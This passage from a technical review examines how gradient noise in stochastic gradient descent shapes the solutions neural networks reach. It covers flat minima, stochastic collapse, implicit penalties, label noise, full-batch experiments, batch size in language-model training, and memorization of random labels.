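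The theorem requires squared-error loss, a minimum with zero training loss, and a network that behaves almost linearly nearby. Language models in pretraining meet none of these conditions exactly. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) examines the whole course of training. In full gradient descent, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian tends to rise to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stay there. In SGD, the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches, settles at 2/η. This average is generally higher than the largest eigenvalue for the full data, which therefore stays below 2/η. That fits the older observation that small batches and large learning rates are associated with flatter minima.

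### Collapse onto simpler networks

The noise can also favour particular networks even where the loss is higher. Consider a positive weight w that changes according to

dw = a·w dt + σ·w dW

where dW is a small random shock with mean zero. On average over many runs, w grows at the rate a. A typical run does worse, because gains and losses multiply. If w rises by 60% and then falls by 50%, the average change is +5%, but w ends at 80% of where it started. In the continuous equation, log w drifts at

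a − σ²/2

With a = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the drift is 0.1 − 0.125 = −0.025, and w goes to zero in almost every run. With σ = 0.4, the drift is 0.1 − 0.08 = 0.02, and w grows.

At w = 0 both the growth and the noise vanish, so w stays at 0. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin et al., 2023) shows that neural networks have many arrangements of weights that training likewise cannot leave. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, and its activation function gives zero for an input of zero, then every example has a zero gradient for those weights, so they stay at zero. If two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they get identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as a single neuron. Close to either arrangement, the gradient and the noise both shrink in proportion to the distance from it, as in the equation for w.

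A positive a means the full gradient pushes the weights away from the trap, because the network would fit the data better with the neuron alive or with the two neurons distinct. Enough noise can still remove a neuron that would have lowered the training loss. The noise term σ² is proportional to η/B. For example, the loss ¼(w² − 0.1)² has minima at about ±0.32 and a peak at zero, and near the peak a = 0.1. With σ = 0.5 the weight ends up on the peak, whereas gradient descent without noise would end there only if it started there.

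This becomes a filter on what a network learns. Chen and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear network that has to learn several independent components of the relation between inputs and outputs, each with its own strength s. With noise of amplitude ζ, the network learns a component only if

s > ηζ²/2

If ηζ² is 0.5, the threshold is 0.25, so the network learns a component with strength 2 and never learns one with strength 0.1. Noise-free training also learns strong components first, but it eventually learns the weak ones too. When the learning rate drops later in training, the threshold drops too, but by then the weights for weak components are near zero and take a long time to grow back. This would explain why a long period at a high learning rate can improve test accuracy even after the loss has stopped falling.

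The filter selects patterns by how strongly they appear in the training data. This helps in the linear model, because the weak components it removes mostly come from random errors in the data. But the same filter would keep a strong spurious feature and might remove a genuine but rare exception to a rule.

The evidence from real networks only partly fits the theory. In VGG-16 and ResNet-18, trained on small photographs, Chen and colleagues found large groups of nearly identical neurons, and higher learning rates left fewer distinct ones. Keeping the learning rate at 0.1 for longer before lowering it to 0.01 also left fewer distinct neurons and improved test accuracy. But batch size had no simple effect on the number of distinct neurons, which fits poorly with a theory in which the noise depends on η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size. A higher learning rate also makes every step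 longer, which may explain some of its effect.

### The penalty proportional to η/B

Noise can also act like a small extra term in the loss. Suppose two batches have gradients g₁ and g₂ at the current weights. A step on the first batch moves the weights by −ηg₁, which changes the second batch's gradient by about −ηH₂g₁, where H₂ is the Hessian of the second batch's loss. In the reverse order, the first batch's gradient changes by about −ηH₁g₂. Compared with descent on the full loss in infinitely small steps, the average of the two orders includes an extra small push towards weights where ‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖² is lower.

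Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved this for a whole pass through the data. On average over all orders of the batches, SGD behaves like slow descent on

loss + (η/4) × average of ‖g‖² over batches

The average of ‖g‖² is the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the batch gradients. For small batches this variance is about Tr(Σ)/B, so the part of the penalty that comes from noise is about

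(η/4B) · Tr(Σ)

Between two regions with the same loss, SGD therefore tends to drift towards the one where the examples have more similar gradients.

The proof assumes that the learning rate times the number of steps in a pass is small. With 5,000 steps at η = 0.1, that product is 500. Smith and colleagues call this assumption an extreme approximation and accept that the omitted terms may matter in practice. The result also describes the average path, not any single run. At a minimum where the network fits every example exactly, every single-example gradient is zero, and so is the penalty. The penalty can affect which of these minima SGD reaches, but it can't move the weights from one to another.

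One consequence concerns inputs that have nothing to do with the label. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, considered linear networks with squared-error loss, in which the irrelevant inputs are uncorrelated with the relevant ones. On average, each SGD step multiplies a first-layer weight on an irrelevant input by

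1 − ηam − (η²/2B)·a²c²

Here m is the mean square of the input, a measures how strongly the later layers use the first layer's output, and c depends on how widely the input varies. Without noise, the last term is zero. With a = m = 1, c² = 2 and η = 0.1, the factor is 0.90 for full gradient descent and 0.89 for SGD with a batch size of 1.

That difference is small, and a more important one appears later in training. In full gradient descent, the later layers may stop using an irrelevant input while the first layer still carries it. Then a is zero, and the first-layer weight stops changing. When the network can't fit the data exactly, SGD keeps fluctuating after the loss stops falling, so the weight can keep shrinking. In the simplest two-layer network, learning the function takes on the order of 1/η steps, and removing the irrelevant input from the first layer takes on the order of B/η².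 At η = 0.01, ignoring constants that depend on the data, the network learns the function in 100 steps, but removing the input takes 10,000 steps with a batch size of 1 and 320,000 with a batch size of 32. A run could easily end before then.

### Label noise

Theorists often study a variant of SGD that adds a fresh random error of ±s to every label at every step. This variant is useful because the noise persists after the network fits the data, so the weights keep moving along the valley of zero-loss solutions. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that close to a zero-loss minimum, this noise acts like a penalty on the squared gradient of the network's output, summed over the training examples.

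With squared-error loss, that sum is proportional to the trace of the Hessian, Tr(H). At a zero-loss minimum, the label noise in a mini-batch gradient has covariance s²H/B, so a direction with twice the curvature has twice the noise variance. The gradient also pulls the weights back twice as strongly in that direction, so for small η the weights fluctuate with the same variance, ηs²/2B, in every curved direction. Fluctuations of equal size raise the loss more where the curvature is higher, and together they raise the average loss by (ηs²/4B)·Tr(H). This increase is the penalty, and it makes the weights drift along the set of zero-loss minima toward lower Tr(H).

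Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended this from the area right around a minimum to long movements along the valley, provided training starts close to a zero-loss minimum. They also found that at large learning rates, the penalty on a direction grows faster than its curvature. When the learning rate η and the curvature h satisfy ηh = 1, the penalty is 39% higher than the simple formula gives.

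In at least one model, the shape of the noise determines whether SGD finds the true solution. *Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) studies a model that predicts the sum of vᵢ²xᵢ, where the xᵢ are inputs and the vᵢ are weights. Only a few inputs affect the true answer, and there are far fewer examples than weights, so many predictors fit the data. With label noise and a suitable learning-rate schedule, SGD finds the true weights with high probability, however large the starting weights are. With Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction, SGD fails to find them even when the true answer is always zero. The weights never settle, because the region of weights that fit the data reasonably well is infinitely large.

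The mechanism is the same as in stochastic collapse. Label noise moves each vᵢ by an amount proportional to vᵢ, so weights that aren't needed to fit the data shrink towards zero. Isotropic noise moves small weights as much as large ones, so it keeps pushing weights near zero away from it. HaoChen and colleagues also compared the two kinds of noise on VGG-19, using photographs in 100 classes. Adding label noise to large-batch training improved results by around 15%, matching small-batch training, while isotropic noise at the best strength they found improved them by around 2%.

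They conclude that gradient noise has two separate biases, one towards flat minima and one towards regions where the noise is weak. In their model, the bias towards flat minima isn't enough to find the true weights, because many wrong solutions also have moderate curvature.

### The rescaling objection

Much of this theory is about sharpness, and Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that sharpness isn't a property of the function a network computes. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which set negative numbers to zero and leave positive ones unchanged. If we double all the weights into a layer of these neurons and halve all the weights out of it, the network gives the same output for every input, but the Hessian changes.

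The smallest example is a network with two weights that computes u·w·x, with loss ½(uw − 1)². Every pair with uw = 1 is a minimum and gives the same function. At these minima, the Hessian's only nonzero eigenvalue is u² + w², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), so we can make the minimum as sharp as we like by choosing the pair. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that such changes in sharpness can arbitrarily alter any correlation between flatness and performance on new data.

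A partial answer is that SGD doesn't leave the choice of pair open. Let e be the derivative of a batch's loss with respect to the product uw. The gradient is then we for u and ue for w, and one step of SGD multiplies u² − w² by exactly

1 − η²e²

At a minimum of the full loss, e is zero for full gradient descent, so the imbalance between u and w stays. In SGD, e varies from batch to batch unless the network fits every example, so the imbalance shrinks. If η = 0.1 and e² averages 1, it shrinks by about 1% per step, and within a thousand steps (10, 0.1) becomes almost (1, 1). *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) proves that this balancing happens in any model with such a rescaling symmetry. In its two-weight example, isotropic noise instead makes the weights drift ever further along the valley. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic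 Gradient Descent* (2024) extends the result to a wider class of symmetries, each with a single balance point that doesn't depend on where training started.

So the sharpness of an SGD solution isn't just an accident of scale. But the balance point may not be the flattest one. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) solved deep linear networks with several outputs and noisy labels, for small learning rates. In these networks, SGD minimizes gradient fluctuations. Outputs with noisier labels contribute more to these fluctuations, whereas sharpness counts all outputs equally. SGD therefore reaches the flattest solution only if the label noise is equally strong in every output and uncorrelated between them. In a very deep network with two outputs whose label noise has standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, their formula gives a solution about 25 times as sharp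 as the flattest one.

Xu and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks, including transformers, and found sharper solutions as the label noise became less even. In the linear case, the sharpening stopped when they switched to full gradient descent, so the noise was the cause. They suggest that language is naturally uneven in this way, because "the" is easier to predict than a noun or a verb. If so, more gradient noise may not make a language model's minimum flatter.

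Another answer to Dinh and colleagues is to measure sharpness in a way that rescaling can't change. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses Tr(F⁻¹H), where F is the Fisher matrix and H is the Hessian, and argues that SGD favours minima where this is small. The argument assumes that F has an inverse near every minimum. This assumption fails in the situation that gave rise to the objection, because the output doesn't change along the valley uw = 1, so F has a zero eigenvalue there and no inverse. Where F does have an inverse and equals the Hessian, as it does under ideal conditions, the measure equals the number of weights and is therefore the same at every minimum.

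### From weights to functions

Noise affects a network's behaviour only if it changes the function the network computes, and often it doesn't. All the minima in Xu and colleagues' linear model compute the same function, and the noise affects only how that function is divided between the layers. Removing first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs also leaves the function largely unchanged. Beneventano and colleagues report similar losses for full gradient descent and SGD, although only SGD with small batches removed those weights. Leftover weights could still matter if later fine-tuning made the upper layers use them again, but the theory doesn't cover that case.

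In stochastic collapse and in the sparse model of HaoChen and colleagues, noise selects between different functions. In stochastic collapse, a component that the network never learns is missing from its predictions. In the sparse model, two weight vectors that fit the same few examples can give different predictions on every new one. In both cases, the selected function is simpler, meaning that it has fewer active parts. Whether it is also better depends on the task. Label noise recovers the true weights in the sparse model because most of them are zero. If every input contributed a little, the same pull towards zero would probably make the predictions worse.

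Flatness is an even less reliable guide to the function a network learns. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) describes three cases among two-layer ReLU networks, depending on the data and the exact architecture. In the first, flat solutions provably do well on new data. In the second, some of the flattest solutions do badly, and algorithms that minimize sharpness find them. In the third, such bad solutions also exist, but the algorithms still find good ones, for reasons that flatness can't explain.

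Gradient noise has no effect on some weights. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are blank in every image, so the first-layer weights on them never get a gradient. In Beneventano and colleagues' analysis, only weight decay shrinks these weights. Without it, the network's response to a mark in the corner depends partly on its random initial weights. This limit is serious because the inputs for which we most want to predict a network's behaviour may contain features that never varied in training.

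These results for plain SGD don't automatically carry over to other optimizers. Suppose we train the two-weight network with an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, as Adam roughly does when noise dominates. While u and w are both positive, their gradients, w·e and u·e, have the same sign, so both weights move by the same amount at every step and u − w never changes. If the learning rate is small, a network that starts near (10, 0.1) therefore stays there, at a sharpness of about 100, whereas SGD would have taken it to (1, 1) with the same data and mini-batches.

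## Experiments that remove, add or reshape the noise

With enough compute, an experimenter can remove gradient noise by using the gradient on all the data at every step, and can then add any other noise in its place. This allows fairly direct tests of the theory. Most of these tests train small image classifiers and measure their accuracy on new images of the same kind, so they provide more evidence about which solution training reaches than about how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations.

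### Same strength, different shape

Zhu and colleagues started from the sharp minimum that full gradient descent had found for their small clothing classifier. They continued with the full gradient plus artificial noise, scaled to the same expected squared length as the noise of SGD with batches of 20. Only the shape differed:

- Isotropic noise left the weights stuck in the sharp minimum, and so did isotropic noise at the best strength a search could find.
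- Noise with SGD's variance for every single weight, but no correlation between weights, also left them stuck.
- Noise confined to the 20 strongest directions of SGD's covariance got them out. So did noise confined to the 20 sharpest directions of the Hessian, or to the single sharpest one.

The runs that escaped reached flatter minima and did better on test images. The second result is the most informative, because that noise was anisotropic and had the right variance for each weight. It lacked the correlations that align noise with the sharp directions, which usually combine many weights. But noise in a single direction also succeeded, so escape doesn't require a faithful copy of SGD noise.

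On VGG-11, a larger image network, SGD again did better than isotropic or uncorrelated noise, both on photographs and on pictures of house numbers. The noise variants aligned with the sharp directions required too much computation to test on this network. The escape tests also start from a minimum chosen for being bad, which ordinary training might never approach.

*On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to match the full covariance of SGD's noise in a large network, even though the covariance matrix is too large to store. A mini-batch gradient is a weighted sum of the single-example gradients, with weight 1/B for each of the B examples in the batch and 0 for the rest. Replacing these weights with random numbers that have the same mean and covariance gives noise with exactly SGD's covariance but a different distribution.

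In the earlier example, the four gradients were (3, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). A batch with the first and third examples has weights ½, 0, ½, 0 and gives the gradient (2, 0.5). Normally distributed weights might be 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, which give (1.6, 0.1). Over many draws, the gradients from both methods have the same average and covariance.

Wu and colleagues found that noise from several such distributions improved performance on new data much as SGD noise does. They argued that this is expected when the loss is quadratic, because the gradient is then linear in the weights, so the noise adds up linearly and the expected loss depends only on the noise's mean and covariance.

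Their networks used momentum and batch normalization, so the match was not exact. Li and colleagues used neither. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, SGD with batches of 125 reached 89.4% test accuracy, compared with 89.3% for full gradient descent with Gaussian noise of matched covariance and 75.5% for full gradient descent without noise. The benefit of noise is smaller than that last gap, because all three runs used the same learning rate, and Li and colleagues trace a sudden drop in the noise-free run to an interaction between normalization and weight decay.

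Their second test changes the noise gradually. It replaces each step with l steps at a learning rate of η/l, and each of these uses the gradients of two independent batches in the combination

½(1 + √(2l−1)) · g₁ + ½(1 − √(2l−1)) · g₂

For l = 5 this is 2g₁ − g₂. The coefficients add up to 1, so the average gradient stays the same. Their squares add up to l, so the noise covariance is l times as large. If the gradients hardly change over l small steps, those steps together give the weights the same average movement and noise covariance as one ordinary step. But the movement is split into smaller pieces, and their sum is closer to a normal distribution. On image tasks, test accuracy stayed the same as l grew.

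Together, these experiments are good evidence that, for image classifiers, the covariance of the noise matters and the rest of its distribution hardly matters. They count against explanations of ordinary SGD that depend on heavy tails.

### Adding heavy tails on purpose

Heavy-tailed noise might still have an effect if added deliberately. Wang and colleagues found no heavy tails in the noise of their image networks, then added them. They took the difference between a small-batch and a larger-batch gradient as a sample of the noise, multiplied it by a heavy-tailed random number, and added the result to the small-batch gradient. They then limited the length of each step, which is a common technique called *gradient clipping*.

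For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs, the results were:

| Method | Test accuracy | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Large batches | 69.39% | 2.043 |
| Small batches | 74.42% | 0.050 |
| Small batches, clipped | 74.38% | 0.039 |
| Small batches, heavy-tailed noise, no clipping | 40.50% | 2.046 |
| Small batches, heavy-tailed noise, clipped | 75.69–75.87% | 0.024–0.037 |

Sharpness here is the average change in training loss after a small random change to the weights. Clipped heavy-tailed noise gave a similar gain, from 89.54% to 90.67%, when training used random flips and crops of the images and a decaying learning rate. The gain was much larger on a harder set of photographs in 100 classes, from 56.32% to 65.44%.

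Clipping helps because it makes wide basins harder to leave than narrow ones. If no step can be longer than 0.5, a weight can leave a basin whose edge is 0.4 away in one big jump, but it needs two if the edge is 0.6 away. Big jumps are rare, and two in quick succession are rarer still. In Wang and colleagues' one-dimensional theory with a tail index of 1.2, the escape time grows like (1/η)^1.2 when one jump is enough and like (1/η)^1.4 when two are needed. At η = 0.001, a two-jump escape takes about four times as long as a one-jump escape, ignoring constants.

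The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of heavy tails. The injected noise also increased the total noise, and none of the methods compared adds Gaussian noise of equal strength. Unlike the ordinary small-batch runs, the heavy-tailed runs with clipping ended with 5,000 large-batch steps without added noise. I therefore read the result as evidence that strong, controlled noise can lead to a different solution, not that ordinary SGD benefits from heavy tails.

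### Sweeps of the noise temperature

The most common experiment changes only the strength of the noise, by varying η/B. The main result of *Three Factors* comes from this kind of experiment. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a four-layer network on images of clothing for 300 passes through the data, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000, and kept only the runs that reached about 100% training accuracy. Runs with a higher η/B ended at flatter minima and did better on validation images. Runs with the same ratio did about equally well, whatever the batch size.

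Because this sweep fixes the number of passes, it confounds temperature with the amount of training. The number of steps is proportional to 1/B, so the learning rate summed over all steps is proportional to η/B. Measured by that sum, a run at twice the temperature has also had twice as much training. Selecting runs with full training accuracy doesn't remove the difference, because the usual classification loss keeps falling after every image is classified correctly, and the curvature tends to fall with it.

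A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to a matched-loss comparison. VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate ended with a training loss of 0.056, a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 19.5 and a test accuracy of 88.2%. When the batch size instead switched back and forth by a factor of five, the loss was almost the same (0.057), but the eigenvalue was 9.0 and the accuracy 90.2%. Switching the learning rate by the same factor gave similar results. Since the batch-size schedule kept the learning rate constant, noise is a plausible cause, although the cyclic schedules had an extra setting to tune, the cycle length.

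The equivalence between runs with the same η/B also has limits. When Jastrzębski and colleagues multiplied η = 0.1 and B = 50 by the same factor, results stopped matching once the factor was too large, and this happened at a smaller factor when the training set was smaller.

### When noise helps and when it hurts

More noise isn't always better. In *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023) mapped test error against the noise temperature and the scale of the network's initial output. At a large scale, called the *lazy* regime, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the network behaves almost like a linear model and its internal features hardly change. At a small scale, the weights have to change a lot, and the network learns features suited to the task.

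To rule out differences in training time, they used a loss that is exactly zero once every example is classified correctly by a fixed margin, and trained each network until the loss reached zero. They varied the learning rate η at a fixed, small batch size B, after checking that only the ratio η/B mattered in that range.

With 1,024 training images, the lowest test errors came from networks that learned features, at a temperature proportional to the highest at which training still converged. In the lazy regime, the effect of noise depended on the task. For a fully connected network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even, increasing the noise raised the error slightly at first, then lowered it just before training became unstable. For a convolutional network that separated animals from other objects, noise only raised the error. With more training images, this network also began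 to benefit from noise at high temperatures.

The temperature at which noise starts to matter falls as the training set grows. In the lazy regime it fell roughly as P^−0.5, where P is the number of training examples, so a training set 100 times larger lowers the threshold about tenfold. For networks that learned features, the exponent was between −0.5 and −0.9, with an uncertainty of about 0.2. Noise from a given learning rate and batch size can therefore matter on a large dataset even if it has almost no effect on a small one.

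Sclocchi and colleagues explain this without appealing to flat minima. Noise adds weight in directions unrelated to the label. To still fit every example, the network has to grow larger weights in the directions that matter, which takes longer and moves the weights further from their starting point. In the lazy regime, test error began to improve once the weights had moved about the same distance, whatever the size of the training set, although the temperature needed to move them that far differed.

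If noise works by making the weights travel further, holding the distance they travel constant removes the effect under study. Comparing runs at equal distance can show only whether noise has an effect beyond increasing that distance.

### Training without any noise

If noise were essential, full-batch training could never match SGD. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, set out to match it at any cost. They trained ResNet-18 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at every step and added one change after another:

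| Training method | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same number of passes | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty added, learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 images, not 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The first two changes give the run more steps and prevent overly long ones. They close about 91% of the gap without imitating noise, so most of the apparent benefit of noise came from poor optimization in the run without it.

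With clipping, the full-batch run reached a training loss similar to SGD's, but its error on new images was still about 6%, compared with about 4% for SGD. Because the training losses were similar, the remaining gap of about two percentage points may be due to implicit bias.

The penalty on squared gradient lengths that Smith and colleagues derived for SGD closed this remaining gap. Geiping and colleagues computed it on fixed blocks of images, so it involved no randomness. Adding it to SGD made no significant difference (95.81%), as one would expect if SGD already had its effect. Randomness is thus unnecessary, but the bias it produces may still matter. The experiment supports the theory that noise acts partly like this penalty.

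Two simple kinds of added noise did not work as substitutes. Adding simple random noise to the full gradient lowered the accuracy of the 300-step run to 61.41%, and adding noise proportional to the gradient raised it only to 79.25%.

The runs in the table still used random flips and crops, which are another source of noise. To remove it, Geiping and colleagues generated ten altered versions of each image in advance and trained on all of them at every step. This deterministic run reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same enlarged set. The recipe also worked on other networks with little or no retuning. ResNet-152 reached 96.21% with it and 95.80% with SGD, while VGG-16 reached 93.91% with it and 94.42% with SGD.

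Equal accuracy is a weak test of whether two networks have learned the same thing. A network with 95.7% accuracy gets about 430 of 10,000 images wrong. If two such networks made their errors on entirely different images, they would disagree on about 860.

### Fork in the road or golden path

The experiments so far all repeat their training data many times, while much language-model pretraining uses each piece of text about once. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) call these offline and online training in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, and find that noise plays a different role in each.

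The first pair of experiments used ResNet-18 and a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million images. The second used GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and C4, a large collection of web text. The offline runs used small subsets of this data, with 50,000 images and about 100 million tokens. In those runs, large batches lowered the test loss faster at first but then levelled off at a higher loss than small batches. In the online runs, larger batches had the lower loss after any given number of steps. A third pair, with a modern convolutional network trained on photographs, showed the same pattern, although its "online" runs made ten passes over randomly altered images instead of a single pass.

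Noise didn't improve the test loss in online training, where a model never sees an example twice and so can't memorize it. This result is informative because noise could have helped without preventing memorization. Vyas and colleagues point out that weight decay, which is often used to prevent memorization, still improved the test loss in an online run.

Two explanations fit the online results. Under the *fork in the road* hypothesis, different amounts of noise send training into different regions of the loss landscape, where the network learns different functions. Under the *golden path* hypothesis, all runs follow roughly the path of noise-free gradient descent, and noise only slows them and makes them fluctuate around it.

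A bowl-shaped loss illustrates the golden path. Take a single weight w with loss ½w² and learning rate η = 0.1. Each step multiplies w by 0.9 and adds noise with mean zero, so after ten steps the average over many runs is 0.35 times the starting value, the same as without noise. The noise only spreads the runs around this average, which raises their expected loss. In real networks, the average isn't guaranteed to match the noiseless run, because the gradients aren't linear in the weights.

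To tell the hypotheses apart, Vyas and colleagues lowered the noise partway through a run. They trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 sequences for 2,880 steps, 60% of the run, and then switched to batches of 512 without changing the learning rate. If the small batches had led the model along a different path, the loss shouldn't return to the large-batch curve after the switch. Instead, the loss fell sharply, and from then on its curve was almost identical to that of a model trained with large batches from the start, but some steps behind. For ResNet-18 there was no delay. When they switched from large batches to small ones, the loss jumped and then followed the small-batch curve.

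Models with the same loss can make different predictions, so the study also compared their predictions. For each input it computed the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' probabilities. If one model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the distance is 0.1. Shortly after the switch, the average distance between the switched model and a large-batch model at the same loss was nearly the same as the distance between two large-batch models that differed only in their random seed. Switching at other points in training gave the same result.

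This is strong evidence for the golden path hypothesis on these tasks. Vyas and colleagues conclude that small batches offer only a computational advantage in online training. Their hypothesis is about losses and functions, and they accept that, taken literally, it fails for the weights.

### Small batches in language-model training

Later work on language models seems at first to contradict this, because small batches often perform best. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens, using batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 sequences and four optimizers, including SGD, Adam and Muon. After thorough tuning, every optimizer did best at the smallest batch size, and the differences between optimizers grew with batch size. At 1.3 billion parameters, plain SGD with a batch size of 1 matched a standard AdamW setup with a batch size of 512, and Adam with a batch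 size of 1 beat it.

The difference comes from what the experimenters held constant. Vyas and colleagues compared runs after equal numbers of steps, so their GPT-2 runs with batches of 512 used eight times as much text as those with batches of 64. Marek and colleagues compared runs on equal amounts of text, so their runs with the smallest batches took 4,096 times as many steps as those with the largest. When Vyas and colleagues plotted their ResNet-18 results against the number of examples instead of steps, larger batches did worse too.

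So small batches may have done better in both sets of results only because they allow more steps. Marek and colleagues suggest that language-model training usually stops far from a minimum, where the gradient is still large compared with the noise. A small batch then gives nearly as good a direction as a large one for much less computation.

Their tuning results also suggest that a lot of extra noise does little harm. As the batch size increased from 1 to 1,024, the best learning rate for Adam grew only about threefold, compared with the factor of 32 expected under the square-root rule. The best run with a batch size of 1 was therefore about ten times as noisy, measured by η/√B, as the best run at 1,024, and its loss was no worse.

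Merrill and colleagues doubled the batch size during one pretraining run, and the results also fit the golden path. Before the final phase, this run's loss was 0.0166 lower than that of a run with small batches throughout. After the learning rate had fallen to zero in both runs, the difference was only 0.0053. If noise mostly adds a temporary excess to the loss, the gap should shrink as the noise fades. A third run, with large batches from the start, took 75% fewer steps but ended with the highest loss. The run with the growing batch showed no sign of harm on other text or on downstream tasks, though Merrill and colleagues caution that such effects are difficult to measure precisely.

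Dang and colleagues found that a larger jump in batch size, in their case sixteenfold, can do lasting damage. Since the amount of data was fixed, this damage too may result from taking fewer steps rather than from the two runs heading towards different functions.

### How far the golden path reaches

Vyas and colleagues tested their models on fresh data from the same source as the training data. Refusals and sycophancy depend on inputs that are rare in or absent from web text, so an average over ordinary text is weak evidence about these behaviours.

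Suppose one token in 100,000 bears on whether a model refuses. If the loss on those tokens rises by 1, the probability of the right token falls to about 37% of its previous value, but the average loss rises by only 0.00001. That is about 500 times smaller than the difference of 0.0053 between Merrill and colleagues' runs, which counts as a close match. Average total variation distance would also barely change.

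Inputs outside the training distribution pose a more basic problem. A classifier that recognizes cows by the grass and one that recognizes them by their shape can give identical outputs on the training images and still disagree about a cow on a beach. The golden-path experiments don't rule out that noise affects which of the two a network becomes.

Before Vyas and colleagues lowered the noise, small-batch and large-batch models with the same loss differed more in their predictions, even on familiar data, than two large-batch models did. Comparing runs at the same loss while their noise levels still differ can therefore show a difference that would vanish after a short period of low-noise training. Most training runs end with a low learning rate, which should remove much of this difference, but the GPT-2 experiments kept the learning rate constant.

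The comparison with random seeds can also miss a systematic effect of noise. Two models trained with different seeds could disagree on, say, 5% of inputs, scattered at random. A model trained with more noise could also disagree with each of them on 5% of inputs, but always on the same kind of input. The average distance between models would be the same in both cases.

Fine-tuning raises a further doubt because it often makes several passes over a small dataset, which puts it closer to the offline case. Vyas and colleagues expect batch size to matter more when data are scarce. But repetition doesn't guarantee an effect. In their experiments, offline runs followed the online ones for most of training before diverging, so a fine-tuning run of one or two passes may end before noise has an effect. And in Sclocchi and colleagues' image networks, smaller training sets needed a higher temperature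 before noise mattered.

Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3, a language model with 4 billion parameters, for five passes through a set of mathematics problems, trying eight learning rates for each method. They could reduce Adam's batch size from 16 to 1 once they had adjusted the length of its running average. They measured only how well the models solved mathematics problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether batch size changed anything else about them. Even a difference in behaviour could not have been attributed to noise alone, because a batch size of 1 means sixteen times as many steps.

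## How noise affects memorization

A network memorizes an example when it fits the example without learning any general rule that explains it. In experiments by Vyas and colleagues, small batches improved the final test loss only in runs that repeated data, so it is reasonable to ask whether noise affects memorization.

Researchers measure memorization by replacing some of the training labels with random ones. If an image of a 3 has the label 8, no rule about digits predicts that label, so the network can output 8 only by storing something about that image. Above-chance accuracy on the random labels shows how much the network has memorized. Researchers measure how well it has learned the rule by its accuracy on new, correctly labelled images, and a network can have high accuracy on both.

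### Two results from 2017

Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after replacing 25% or 50% of the training labels with random ones. They used learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1, batch sizes from 25 to 1,000, and 1,000 passes through the data. Among networks that fitted at least 99.9% of the random labels, those trained with a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) did better on validation images, whether the higher ratio came from a smaller batch or a larger learning rate.

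Every network in the comparison had memorized almost all the random labels, so noise didn't prevent memorization here. The networks differed in how much this memorization reduced their accuracy on other images. A network might store a wrong label by changing its output for one image only or for many similar images, and the second way reduces accuracy more. However, as in the temperature sweep, smaller batches also meant more training steps, which may explain some of the benefit.

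Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, seem to have found the opposite, that less gradient noise helps a network cope with wrong labels. They kept all the correctly labelled examples and added up to 100 randomly labelled ones for each. Even at 100 to 1, a convolutional network reached 91% accuracy on MNIST, although only about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 expected by chance. When they varied the batch size from 32 to 256, larger batches coped better with the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, the best learning rate fell as they added more wrong labels. Larger batches and lower learning rates both reduce gradient noise.

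Rolnick and colleagues propose that gradients from random labels largely cancel within a batch, while those from correct labels add up. With 20 random labels for each correct one, a batch of 32 contains on average 1.5 of the original correctly labelled examples, and a batch of 256 contains 12. The random part of the average gradient is about 2.8 times smaller in the larger batch. To imitate an infinitely large batch, they trained on the expected mix of labels for each image instead of on sampled labels, and accuracy no longer fell as the share of random labels grew.

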